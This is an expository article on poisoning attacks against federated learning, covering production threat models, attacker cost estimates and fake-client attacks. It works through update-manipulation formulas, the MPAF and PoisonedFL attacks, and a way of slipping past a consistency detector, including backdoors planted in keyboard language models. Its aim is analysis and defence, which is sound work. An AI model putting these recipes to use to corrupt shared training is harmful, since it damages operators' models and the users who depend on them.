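# Poisoning attacks on production federated learning: realistic threat models and what small experiments show

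## How does federated learning work, and how can a client poison it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server sends the current model to the owners' devices or computers, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the changes, which the server merges into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the technique in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where the most useful data, such as typed messages, is also the data people least want to upload.

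Because the server never sees the data, a malicious client can send back changes meant to spoil the model, which researchers call poisoning. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Many papers report that a few malicious clients can ruin a federated model, and some claim that a server which simply averages the results cannot train at all if even one client is malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a study with two authors from Google Research, instead concludes that federated learning is "highly robust in practice even when using simple, low-cost defenses". It criticises earlier attack papers for giving the attacker up to 25 per cent of all clients, which would mean 250 million phones for Google's keyboard Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. The study tested only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so its conclusion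 does not cover attacks that plant a hidden behaviour.

### One round, step by step

Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey by researchers from Google and many universities, break a typical round into five steps:

1. **Selection.** From the population of N clients that could take part, the server picks a cohort of n. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
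2. **Broadcast.** Each selected client downloads the current shared model, w, and a training program.
3. **Local training.** Client k runs the program on its own data and ends up with a slightly different model, wₖ.
4. **Aggregation.** The client sends its update, uₖ = wₖ − w, and the server combines the n updates by some formula, the aggregation rule.
5. **New shared model.** The server adds the combined update to w, sometimes after scaling it, and the next round begins.

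For phones, the survey's order-of-magnitude estimates are one million to ten billion devices in total, 50 to 5,000 devices in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

Phones do not use the model for live suggestions while it is still being trained. Engineers check the finished model by hand, compare it with its predecessor on some users' phones and then release it in stages. A model that an attacker had visibly wrecked would probably fail one of those checks, but a small loss of accuracy is harder to detect. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy has no way of knowing that it could have reached 85.

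### Federated averaging and FedSGD

The standard aggregation rule comes from McMahan and colleagues, who called their algorithm federated averaging, or FedAvg. If client k trained on dₖ examples and the whole cohort on D, then

w_new = (d₁/D)·w₁ + (d₂/D)·w₂ + … + (dₙ/D)·wₙ

The weights add up to one, so this is the same as adding the weighted mean of the updates to the old model w. This is plain averaging, with no check on what the clients send.

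In the simpler FedSGD, a client does no training of its own. It computes a single gradient gₖ, the direction in which the model's error on that client's data rises fastest, and sends that. The server then takes one step the other way:

w_new = w − η·[(d₁/D)·g₁ + … + (dₙ/D)·gₙ]

where η is the step size. FedSGD is the special case of FedAvg in which each client takes exactly one step over all its data at once. Usually FedAvg clients take many more. A client with 600 examples that goes through them twenty times in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before it reports anything. Doing more work on the client cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in McMahan and colleagues' experiments, and Google's *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) names FedAvg as the main algorithm it ran in production.

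The extra local steps in FedAvg probably make a malicious update harder to detect. An honest client produces its update by taking many training steps on private data, and honest clients with different data produce different updates, so the server can predict only roughly what a normal update looks like.

### How one client moves a mean

Suppose a cohort of four clients with equal amounts of data is training a model whose single parameter is currently 2.0. Clients A, B and C are honest, while D is malicious and wants to lower the parameter.

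| Client | Model after local training | Update sent |
|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 2.9 | +0.9 |
| B (honest) | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| C (honest) | 3.1 | +1.1 |
| D (malicious) | none needed | −7.0 |

Without D, the mean update is +1.0 and the new shared model is 3.0. If D sends −1.0, the mean is (3.0 − 1.0)/4 = +0.5, and the model moves half as far as it would without D. If D sends −7.0, the mean is (3.0 − 7.0)/4 = −1.0, and the model moves to 1.0. That is as far as the honest clients would have moved it, but in the opposite direction.

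D can also make the mean equal any target T by sending nT − S, where S is the sum of the honest updates. Here, to move the mean to −1, D sends 4 × (−1) − 3 = −7. D does not know S but can estimate it by first training honestly on ordinary data.

A client can also manipulate its weight in the average, because in the basic scheme each client reports its own number of examples. Suppose the honest clients have 100 each and D claims 700. D's weight is then 0.7, and an update of ordinary size, −1.0, gives a mean of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

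In a larger cohort of 6,500 clients, a size that Google has used for Gboard, with honest updates averaging +1.0, one malicious client sending −1.0 shifts the mean only from 1 to about 0.9997. To drag the mean to −1.0, that client has to send −12,999. Plain averaging allows this, but a server that shrinks oversized updates before averaging prevents it. Real models have millions of parameters, but the same arithmetic applies to each of them.

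### Phones and organisations as clients

Cohort size depends mostly on who the clients are. Cross-device federated learning runs over thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, and the server selects few of them in each round. One example is a keyboard maker training next-word prediction on its users' phones. Avent and colleagues expect 5 per cent or more of a cohort to drop out in a round, and a typical phone to take part only once in a training task.

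Cross-silo federated learning joins at most about a hundred organisations, and normally all of them take part in every round. For example, ten phone makers that each hold typing data could train one keyboard prediction model together without exchanging that data. Real participants include hospitals and banks. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes the training of a large language model across three laboratories of the US National Nuclear Security Administration. If three such participants carry equal weight, each supplies a third of every average, so a single malicious one would have a very large influence on the model, whereas a single malicious phone may have an insignificant one. However, Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that a hostile takeover of the training software is a major risk in this setting, because organisations sign contracts and employ people to maintain their software.

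### Kinds of poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the client's training data but not its software. For example, someone could type thousands of nonsense sentences into a phone and let the unmodified keyboard app learn from them. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software and can send any update. For the keyboard, that means breaking into the phone's operating system, skipping the training step and uploading a vector of numbers computed elsewhere.

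Data poisoning is weaker than model poisoning because the attacker can only send updates that real training would produce on some input. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data can produce the −7 that a model poisoner could submit directly. Still, in the same study, more mislabelled data on a client produced a larger update and more damage. Data poisoning is also easier to spread across clients because it doesn't require breaking into them, and the study puts the realistic value of M, the share of the population that the attacker controls, ten times higher for data poisoning than for model poisoning.

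Attacks also differ in the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all inputs, so the keyboard's suggestions get worse for everyone, which a rival company might want. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, the keyboard might suggest a particular brand whenever someone types "the best phone is" and behave normally otherwise. Average accuracy barely changes, so the usual measurements may not reveal the backdoor.

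An attacker can pursue either aim with either method, and the categories overlap somewhat. Avent and colleagues note that a backdoor triggered by a feature present in every input is effectively an untargeted attack. They also treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, because false data reaches the server as a false update. A defence that stops every bad update would therefore stop both.

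### Secure aggregation

Many federated learning systems hide individual clients' updates from the server to protect privacy. The server therefore cannot use the obvious defence against poisoning, which is to inspect each update and discard the strange ones.

Anyone who reads a single phone's update can list the words its user typed, because a language model typically has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary whose gradient is non-zero only if the user typed that word. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a protocol that gives the server only the sum of the updates. Every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B from the example agree on 5.2. A sends 0.9 + 5.2 = 6.1, and B sends 1.0 − 5.2 = −4.2. The sum is 1.9,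 the same as without the mask. The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so that a masked value looks completely random.

Most of the engineering deals with phones that drop out partway through, because their masks would otherwise stay in the sum. Each phone splits the secrets behind its masks into shares and gives them to the others, so that the remaining phones can help the server remove a missing phone's masks. An extra mask on each update prevents the server from misusing this step to expose the update of a phone that was only slow. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the phones. With about a thousand phones and a million parameters, each phone uploads 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

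With D back in the round, the server receives only the total, −4.0. That total could come from three honest clients and one sending −7.0, or from four clients sending −1.0 each, so the server cannot pick out the outlier, measure the length of anyone's update or work out whom to exclude next time. Bonawitz and colleagues were guarding against a prying server, and their analysis assumes that every user follows the protocol honestly. Clients could prove cryptographically that their hidden updates stay within a permitted range, which would restore a limit on length, but Avent and colleagues described efficient proofs of this kind as a matter for further research.

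Not all federated learning systems use secure aggregation. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) write that Google has deployed two generations of it at scale, but that its adoption has been limited because phones must stay online through several exchanges. Their replacement needs only one message from each phone. Google is using it to gather statistics on how well Android's safety features work, which is a different task from training a model.

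### What is documented about deployments in 2025 and 2026

Shejwalkar and colleagues name three production systems: Gboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese online bank WeBank. The evidence for them is uneven. In 2021 they mentioned WeBank's use of federated learning for credit-risk prediction, but this does not establish that the bank still used it in 2026.

Siri is on the list but fits the description only loosely. Apple's *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) describes a system that runs tests on users' phones to tune the settings of an algorithm for personalised speech recognition. The paper distinguishes this from gradient-based training of a shared model, which is what federated learning means here. An attacker on that system would falsify test results, so the arithmetic of poisoned updates does not apply directly. Apple has also used ordinary federated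 learning. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports training a model that selects apps on users' devices, with only the updates sent to the server.

Gboard is by far the best documented deployment. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports more than thirty Gboard language models trained with federated learning and differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that the finished model depends very little on any one person's data. By July 2025, every Gboard production language model that Google trained on user data used both techniques, according to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025).

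That matters for poisoning because the noise only works if there is a cap on how much one client can contribute. The standard method shortens any update above a set length before averaging, which is the defence known as norm bounding. Gboard has therefore moved beyond plain averaging, which Shejwalkar and colleagues described in 2021 as the only aggregation rule in practical use. Where secure aggregation hides the individual updates, though, the phone has to apply the cap itself, and an attacker who has replaced the phone's software can presumably skip it.

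*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper change that Google has since made in production. Gboard phones now encrypt and upload their training data instead of computing updates. Google's servers then train on the data inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that decrypt it only for programs approved and published in advance. For a Japanese language model, the old system ran 3,000 rounds with cohorts of 6,500 over 38 days, and 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. The models are still small, with at most 10 million parameters so far.

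Google built this for privacy and speed, and its effect on poisoning has to be inferred from the design. Because the phone sends data and the server computes the update, an attacker who takes over the phone's software can no longer write −12,999 into the average. The attacker can still upload any text, so model poisoning becomes close to data poisoning, and the server applies the cap on length where no client can tamper with it. The program in the sealed area also handles each client's data separately, so it could in principle screen out suspicious contributions without any Google employee seeing them. Attackers might not be able to study the screening code. Google has to publish the main program before phones will upload to it, but it can keep private any step that works on one client's data at a time, and load that step only when training runs.

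## What can an attacker control in a production system?

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Two poisoning studies can reach opposite conclusions simply because the attacker controls a quarter of all clients in one and one client in ten thousand in the other. Shejwalkar and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2022) tried to determine which assumptions fit production systems. They listed eight possible threat models for untargeted attacks and argued that only two matter in practice.

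### Objective, knowledge and capability

In their account, the attacker's objective combines three choices. The first is whether to spoil the service for ordinary users (an availability violation) or to get a doctored input past the model (an integrity violation). The second is whether to affect all inputs or only some, and the third is whether to cause one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. For example, a spammer who wants a federated spam filter to let certain advertisements through seeks an integrity violation on a few inputs. A rival company that wants the filter to misjudge everybody's messages seeks an availability violation on all inputs and accepts any error. The rival's attack is called untargeted, and all eight threat models share its objective.

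Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that attackers can read data only on the clients they control. They consider attackers who cannot see the model at all and attackers who can read its parameters and outputs whenever the server selects at least one of their clients. They argue that nobody can learn about the model in training by using the keyboard, because the live suggestions do not come from that model, so an attacker who wants to see it has to break into the device. This claim is probably a little too strong, because an earlier release of the same keyboard model could serve as a rough substitute for the one in training.

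Researchers disagree about how much an attacker normally knows about the model. Avent and colleagues write that attackers in federated learning generally have some view of the parameters, because the server sends the model to every participant. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite the same survey but call the lack of any view the most practical setting. Both can be right, since a phone may hold a model that its owner cannot read. The disagreement is about how hard it is to extract the model from the app. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, a study of spam and malware detection, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) assume that it is easy and let every attacker see the full model, including those who only falsify data. However, they do not let attackers know the server's aggregation rule, as Shejwalkar and colleagues do.

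Capability covers whether the attacker poisons data or the model, and when. In the study's terms, an offline attacker acts once, before training starts, while an online attacker acts repeatedly and adapts to the current model. The attacker's clients may also pool their data and updates.

### Why two of the eight combinations remain

Two options each for access, sight and timing give eight combinations.

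| What the attacker corrupts | Sight of the model in training | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | None | Once | Impossible, because control of the software brings sight of the model |
| Software | None | Repeated | Impossible, for the same reason |
| Software | Full | Once | Unreasonable, because the attacker could carry on and do more damage |
| Software | Full | Repeated | **Kept** |
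| Data | None | Once | **Kept** |
| Data | None | Repeated | Impractical, because the attacker sees nothing to adapt to |
| Data | Full | Once | Unreasonable, because sight requires a break-in, which would allow model poisoning |
| Data | Full | Repeated | Unreasonable, for the same reason |

The study therefore tests data poisoning prepared once by someone who cannot see the model, and model poisoning repeated by someone who can. (The paper's text and its table number these two in opposite order, so the descriptions are a safer guide than the labels.)

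Most of the eliminations are convincing for phones that train locally. The weakest is the one that rules out repeated data poisoning by an attacker who cannot see the model. This attacker can still watch what the released keyboard suggests and change the false data before the next training run, though this feedback is slow.

Google's newer design for Gboard, which trains on the server, is a more serious exception to the table. In this design, an attacker can fully control a phone's software and still see nothing of the model during training, so the combination that the study calls impossible is the normal case.

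### Practical ranges and earlier experiments

The study then sets the numbers it considers realistic beside those in earlier work on untargeted attacks and on defences against them.

| Quantity | What Shejwalkar and colleagues call practical | Earlier untargeted work |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and attack | Cross-device with either kind of poisoning; cross-silo with data poisoning only | Cross-silo with model poisoning |
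| Population, N | 1,000 to 10 billion (cross-device); 2 to 100 (cross-silo) | 50 to 100 |
| Cohort, n | A small fraction of N (cross-device); everyone (cross-silo) | Everyone |
| Attacker fraction, M | At most 0.1% for data poisoning; at most 0.01% for model poisoning | 20% to 50% |
| Average data of an honest client | 50 to 1,000 examples (cross-device) | 50 to 1,000 examples (cross-silo) |
| False data on a malicious client | Up to 100 times the honest average | About the honest average |

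M differs by a factor of 200 to 5,000, depending on which ends of the ranges are compared. The first row also matters, because the earlier experiments use 50 to 100 clients that all take part in every round. This setup resembles a consortium of organisations in which a fifth or more send hostile updates, so we can learn rather little from it about phones, even if the attacker fraction is scaled down.

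Shejwalkar (2023) explains in his doctoral dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, that his earlier attacks used up to 25 per cent malicious clients because most of the defences under test were claimed to withstand that many. It makes sense to test a defence at the limit of its guarantee, but the results don't predict how well the attacks would work against Gboard.

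The "practical" range in the last row of the table favors the attacker more than the earlier work did. The study allows a malicious phone 100 times the usual amount of data on the grounds that the server cannot check how much a phone holds, though a phone can process only a limited amount in one round. Bi and colleagues think this is unrealistic. They argue that a remote attacker can falsify only part of the data on each phone, and that a server could easily detect an unusually large dataset.

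The ranges are also inconsistent at the lower end. In a population of 1,000, a single client is 0.1 per cent, ten times the 0.01 per cent ceiling for model poisoning. An attacker can stay within that ceiling only if there are at least 10,000 clients. The minimum of 1,000 clients is also far below the million or more that Avent and colleagues consider typical, but it allows the critics' own simulations, with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, to count as practical.

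### What it costs to compromise enough phones

The argument for a low M is mainly about cost. At the study's price of about 25 dollars for a cheap device, controlling a quarter of Gboard's installations would take 250 million phones and cost 6.25 billion dollars, which is more than anyone would spend to make a keyboard worse. Controlling 0.01 per cent, the ceiling for model poisoning, would take 100,000 phones and cost 2.5 million dollars.

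Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that, besides buying the phones, the attacker must root every one, which means removing the operating system's restrictions on what the owner can change. The phones must then evade anti-malware scans and services such as Android's SafetyNet, which let apps check whether a device had been tampered with. Google also changes its training tasks often, so the attacker needs skilled engineers to reverse-engineer each new version and keep the malicious code working.

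Buying phones is not the only way to get them. An attacker can rent a botnet, a network of devices that someone else has already infected, provided that it is large, undetected and gives administrative control. Or the attacker can build one by compromising a popular app, or a software component that many apps include, and using unpatched security holes to stay on the devices. The study puts no price on either route. (A bought phone with no ordinary user behind it comes close to being a fake client, and the study separately assumes that production systems keep those out.)

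Because the ceiling is a percentage, the 2.5 million dollar figure also depends on the size of the population. Most training tasks draw on fewer than a billion phones. The Japanese Gboard model that Daly, Xiao and colleagues described had 35.5 million available. The last column below assumes that the attacker spends the full 2.5 million dollars and that the bought phones join the population.

| Population | Phones needed for 0.01% | Cost at $25 each | Attacker fraction with 100,000 phones |
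|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 0.01% |
| 35.5 million | 3,550 | $88,750 | 0.28% |
| 1 million | 100 | $2,500 | 9% |

A budget that buys an attacker one client in ten thousand on the largest deployment buys nearly one in eleven on an app with a million users. The ceiling of 0.01 per cent on attacker-controlled clients is plausible for Gboard as a whole, but cost alone does not justify it for a small app or a language with few speakers.

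These sums would certainly deter a lone vandal. Most criminals would probably hold back too, but because they have more profitable uses for the phones. As Shejwalkar and colleagues observe, a team running 100,000 hijacked phones could use them to steal passwords, commit bank or advertising fraud, or demand ransoms. It could even change the keyboard app's behaviour directly on those phones. Making word suggestions worse for everyone else would earn a criminal nothing. This argument seems stronger than the one from cost because it also applies to someone who already owns a botnet and doesn't need to pay for phones.

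The expense is less of a deterrent to a rival company, the study's own example of who might gain from an untargeted attack. A competitor profits if another firm's product gets slightly worse, and a large technology company can afford 2.5 million dollars. Fear of discovery and prosecution would probably restrain it more than the cost. A government could also afford the attack, but it has no obvious reason to want worse autocomplete. A hidden behaviour aimed at chosen inputs would be a more natural goal.

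According to the study, being an insider at the company that makes the app is one of the more plausible ways to gain control of a double-digit percentage of clients, but an insider could likely control the server as well. Whoever runs the server can change the model directly, without sending false updates, so the fraction of clients the attacker controls would no longer matter.

### Where 0.1 and 0.01 per cent come from

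Shejwalkar and colleagues give these two ceilings as orders of magnitude, not measurements, and cite two sources: the survey by Avent and colleagues and the notes of a 2020 Google workshop on federated learning. Avent and colleagues say that many more clients may be open to data poisoning than to model poisoning, especially among phones. But their discussion of attacks contains neither percentage, and they treat the relation between the two kinds of attack as an open problem. The survey is also not independent of the study that cites it, since Peter Kairouz, one of the survey's two lead editors, co-wrote that study.

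The figures are therefore expert judgement. The experts are well placed to make it, since Google operates the largest system in question and presumably sees how often people tamper with its apps. But readers cannot check the reasoning, and the figures could plausibly be ten times too high or too low.

The ceilings could be tested against data on how many Android phones botnets have controlled at the same time. For a billion installations, the ceilings are a million phones with false data and 100,000 with hijacked software, so a single botnet of a million Gboard phones would exceed the second ceiling tenfold if its operator used it for poisoning. Another useful figure would be the share of phones that fail attestation, the check by which a device proves to a server that its software is intact. That share would set only a lower limit on tampering, because it would leave out the most important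 attackers, whose phones pass the check.

Attestation also doesn't prevent ordinary data poisoning, which leaves the software intact. Avent and colleagues suggest that a phone might one day attest that it computed an update correctly from pictures its own camera took. That would help with photographs, but a similar check wouldn't work for typed text, because a person typing nonsense uses the keyboard exactly as everyone else does.

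For some tasks, an attacker can poison clients without controlling them. Bi and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that phones train on their owners' text messages. A spammer sends messages disguised well enough that the recipients do not mark them as spam, and each phone then learns from them as examples of legitimate mail. Each client costs the spammer only the price of a text message, so the argument that limits attackers with rooted phones to 0.1 per cent of the population does not apply. However, the spammer can falsify only part of each client's data, because the same phones also receive other messages that are labelled correctly.

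The work of Bi and colleagues also shows how loosely researchers use the word "practical". They limit the share of compromised clients to 5 per cent for data poisoning and 1 per cent for model poisoning. They describe these limits as aligned with those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, which are 50 and 100 times lower, at 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. Bi and colleagues' phone simulation has 200 clients, so one client is 0.5 per cent of the total and the stricter limits would allow no attackers.

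### When the clients are organisations

The arithmetic for phones does not apply to cross-silo learning. If ten hospitals train a model together, the smallest possible attack involves one of them, so M is at least 10 per cent. In a consortium of a hundred, the minimum is 1 per cent. Avent and colleagues note that a malicious organisation may also be able to take part in every round and inspect the current model directly, which lets it adjust its attack as training proceeds. Membership of a consortium can therefore give an attacker the conditions that make the strongest threat model so hard to achieve on phones.

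Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that model poisoning is impractical in federated learning between organisations. They base this on the obstacles to carrying out the attack, and do not test the attack itself. An outsider would have to break into a professionally maintained system at a bank or hospital, change its training software and stay undetected throughout training. Members that conspired would all risk being sued for breach of contract, and a member that hacked another would risk prosecution.

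This argument is partly persuasive, because a thief can steal a password file in one intrusion, whereas a poisoner has to keep access from round to round. But the study offers no evidence about how long intruders typically stay in corporate networks. It asserts that large data breaches are short-lived and cannot change a company's infrastructure, citing news reports of leaked passwords.

Contracts are also a weaker protection against a member that turns dishonest on its own. Such a member doesn't need a break-in or accomplices. The other members might also find it hard to prove a breach of contract, because honest organisations with unusual data send unusual updates too. The study's introduction describes federated learning as a way for mutually untrusted parties to collaborate, and competing banks are one of its two examples.

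Adding members does not necessarily make a consortium safer. Suppose each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of having an undetected intruder during training, independently of the others. With ten members, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. With a hundred members it is 63 per cent, although each member has only a hundredth of the influence. I chose the 1 per cent figure for illustration and know of no reason to prefer it to 0.1 or 5 per cent.

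The study does test data poisoning by an organisation's own customers. It simulates 50 organisations, such as banks, that each hold data from the same number of users. Some users are malicious, and each of them submits 100 times the normal amount of data, with false labels. In one version the malicious users all belong to a few organisations, and in the other they are spread evenly across all 50. The tasks are recognising handwritten characters and classifying small photographs. Shejwalkar's dissertation plots the results for malicious shares from 0.01 to 10 per cent, under plain averaging and three more defensive aggregation rules, and the loss of accuracy is negligible throughout.

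Those percentages are shares of users, not organisations. When the malicious users are concentrated, they would fill half of one organisation at 1 per cent of all users, and five of the 50 organisations at 10 per cent. The result for the concentrated version is believable because 45 honest organisations outweigh five that only trained on wrong labels.

The evenly spread version is harder to accept. The study attributes it to the large number of honest users in each organisation, but each malicious user in the study submits as much data as 100 honest ones. If 1 per cent of users are malicious, about half of each organisation's data is false (100 false examples for every 99 honest ones), and training on it ought to do visible harm. The paper plots only the concentrated version and reports that the evenly spread one gave the same results, so this half of the finding deserves less weight. The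 test also assumes that organisations do not clean their data. If they removed mislabelled examples, an attacker would need false data with correct-looking labels, which the study leaves to future work.

Bi and colleagues simulated a situation closer to that of a corrupt member. In their experiment, 20 organisations jointly trained two detectors, one for spam text messages and one for Android malware, and some of the organisations had all their labels reversed. The server used plain averaging. Without an attack, both detectors were about 99 per cent accurate.

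| Malicious organisations out of 20 | Attack impact, spam (points) | Attack impact, malware (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (5%) | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| 2 (10%) | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 4 (20%) | 6.59 | 0.34 |
| 6 (30%) | 20.04 | 1.65 |
| 8 (40%) | 50.20 | 3.64 |

One malicious organisation in 20 makes no measurable difference, and two lower performance by less than a percentage point. With more, the effect depends heavily on the task. With eight, the spam filter does no better than chance, while the malware detector loses less than four points. The spam figures in the middle of the table are unstable. When 20 per cent of organisations are malicious, the standard deviation is about 12 points, nearly twice the loss. In a further test, poisoning a tenth of the data at all 20 organisations also had a negligible effect.

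This suggests that one member with false labels would do little harm in a consortium of ten. In a consortium of three, one member is a third of the total, so the nearest guide is the rows for 30 and 40 per cent, where the results range from a nuisance to a useless model.

All of these figures are for attacks that use false data. Like Shejwalkar and colleagues, Bi and colleagues assume that nobody will take over an organisation's training software, so they did not measure the effect of a single member sending arbitrary updates. The dissertation does include model poisoning in a cross-silo setting. With 20 per cent of clients malicious, the attacks significantly reduced accuracy, even against aggregation rules designed to resist them.

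## Can an attacker use fake clients instead?

The ceilings of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent assume that the attacker has to take over real users' phones. Cao and Gong (2022) argue in *MPAF* that an attacker can create fake clients instead. An emulator imitates an Android phone on an ordinary computer, and current emulators can run many imitation phones at once. The software is free, the attacker fully controls every copy, and there is no owner or anti-malware scan to get past. If the server accepts these imitations as clients, controlling 10 per cent of the client population might cost very little, and the argument that production systems are safe because M is tiny fails.

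The attacker still needs more fake clients when there are more real ones. If there are G real clients, the attacker has to register G × M/(1 − M) fake ones to make up a share M of all clients.

| Genuine clients | Fake clients for M = 1% | Fake clients for M = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10.1 million | 111 million |
| 35.5 million | 359,000 | 3.9 million |
| 1 million | 10,100 | 111,000 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1,111 |

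Even if nobody checked identities, Google would probably notice ten million new Gboard clients that all behaved alike, but a company with 10,000 users might not notice a hundred. Fake clients are therefore a much more plausible threat to small apps than to Gboard. At any scale, an emulated phone can claim to be idle, charging and on wi-fi all day, which a real phone rarely is. Fake clients could therefore make up a larger share of the available clients than of the registered ones.

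### MPAF: dragging the model towards a random one

A fake client has no real data and sees only the shared model that the server sends it. Cao and Gong's attack needs nothing else. The attacker creates a base model, w′, with the same structure as the shared model but with random parameters, so that it does no better than guessing. Whenever the server selects a fake client, that client sends

g = λ(w′ − w)

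where w is the current shared model and λ is a scaling factor, which Cao and Gong set to one million. If a parameter is 2.0 in the shared model and 0.5 in the base model, the fake client sends −1.5 million. This requires no training, so one computer could probably produce updates for a great many clients.

Under plain averaging, MPAF pushes the shared model far past the base model. Cao and Gong's standard set-up has 1,000 genuine and 100 fake clients, and for the image tasks the server multiplies the mean update by 0.01. In a single round, the fake clients then move the shared model about 900 times its distance to the base model. Any enormous vector would do the same damage. In the experiments with plain averaging, fake clients equal to 1 per cent of the genuine ones reduced the model to guessing, and random noise worked as well as MPAF.

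MPAF stands out from simpler attacks only when the server has a defence. Cao and Gong tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and shopping records that the model sorts into 100 types of customer (Purchase). One of the defences was the trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging. On Purchase, 100 fake clients lowered accuracy by 32 points despite this defence, and 250 lowered it by 49. Sending random noise or reversing the model's last change lowered accuracy by at most 4 points with 100 fake clients. On Fashion-MNIST, the server also capped the length of updates. With the best cap, the model reached 68 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 85 per cent without an attack.

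These ratios compare fake clients with genuine ones. 100 fake clients make up 9 per cent of all clients, fake and genuine, and 250 make up 20 per cent.

### PoisonedFL: pushing the same way every round

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) found that MPAF's updates partly cancel each other out. (Gong also co-wrote the MPAF paper.) From one round to the next, more than 35 per cent of the parameters in a fake client's update reversed direction. An older attack that uses knowledge of honest updates showed the effect of these reversals more clearly. For nearly 1,000 rounds, only about 10 per cent of its parameters reversed direction, and the model was badly damaged. Then the rate rose above 40 per cent and the model recovered.

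Suppose a defence cuts the attacker's push on one parameter to 0.01 per round. Over 6,000 rounds, pushes that keep alternating in direction roughly cancel out, while pushes that always go in the same direction add up to 60, minus whatever the honest clients correct.

PoisonedFL therefore fixes the direction before training begins. For each parameter j, every fake client sends

gⱼ = λ · vⱼ · sⱼ

where sⱼ is +1 or −1, chosen at random once and then kept. The direction doesn't need to be clever, because a large enough shift in a random direction ruins a trained model. The other two factors keep the update from looking too strange:

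- **vⱼ is the relative size of the push on each parameter.** The attacker compares the last two shared models, subtracts an estimate of the fake clients' own contribution and copies the sizes of what remains, which roughly reflects the honest updates.
- **λ is the overall length.** It starts at eight times the length of the shared model's last change. The attacker then checks whether the model has moved in the chosen directions over the past 50 rounds. With a million parameters, chance alone would give about 500,000 matches, and more than about 501,200 would occur by luck less than 1 per cent of the time. If there are too few matches, the server is presumably filtering the updates out, and the attacker shortens them by 30 per cent.

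The attacker needs to see the model in consecutive rounds, so the server has to select at least one fake client in nearly every round. This was easy to achieve in Xie and colleagues' experiments, where a sixth of the clients were fake (240, alongside 1,200 genuine ones) and the server selected 10 per cent of all clients in each round. The next table gives accuracy under the trimmed mean. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs and FEMNIST of handwritten characters.

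| Dataset | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9% | 88.7% | 11.3% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.6% | 73.4% | 14.6% | 10% |
| Purchase | 91.7% | 65.0% | 46.1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.3% | 32.3% | 10.0% | 10% |
| FEMNIST | 74.5% | 58.5% | 24.8% | 1.6% |

Norm bounding, the defence closest to Gboard's, did no better, with accuracy under PoisonedFL ending between 4 and 29 per cent on the five datasets. On CIFAR-10, 60 fake clients were enough to break six of the eight defences tested. Varying the share of clients selected per round from 1 to 100 per cent made almost no difference.

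These results are severe, but the lowest ratio of fake to genuine clients that Xie and colleagues tried was 1 per cent, a hundred times the ceiling for model poisoning by compromised phones. The results apply to systems that let fake clients in, and we can't infer from them what one client in ten thousand can do. A keyboard model whose accuracy fell to 10 per cent would also fail the checks before release. Xie and colleagues expect the operator to abandon such a model, so the practical harm is a failed training run.

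A server might try to catch PoisonedFL by looking for clients whose directions never change. Xie and colleagues built such a detector, and it identified the fake clients accurately until the attacker began randomly reversing about 8 per cent of the directions in each round. After that it caught none of them, and the attack still worked. The detector would also be hard to use on phones because it needs each client's updates from several rounds. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, and a typical phone takes part only once in a training task.

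### Mixing a few real clients with many fake ones

In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) tried to connect research on fake clients with research on compromised ones, which had developed separately. They describe a spectrum of attackers and match each part of it to a kind of system. Fake clients are a realistic threat to apps built on insecure third-party platforms, or to models trained on the users of a social network full of fake accounts. Compromised clients are the realistic threat to Gboard, Siri and WeBank. They also propose a hybrid attacker between the two, who compromises a handful of real clients and uses their data to make many fake ones more convincing, for example in a network of traffic cameras or wi-fi routers.

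In the hybrid attack, the attacker copies the data from the real clients, trains an image generator on it, and gives the fake clients synthetic pictures. The fake clients train on those pictures to produce a rough estimate of an honest update. The attacker then changes that update as much as possible without triggering the server's defence, which the attacker knows in these experiments.

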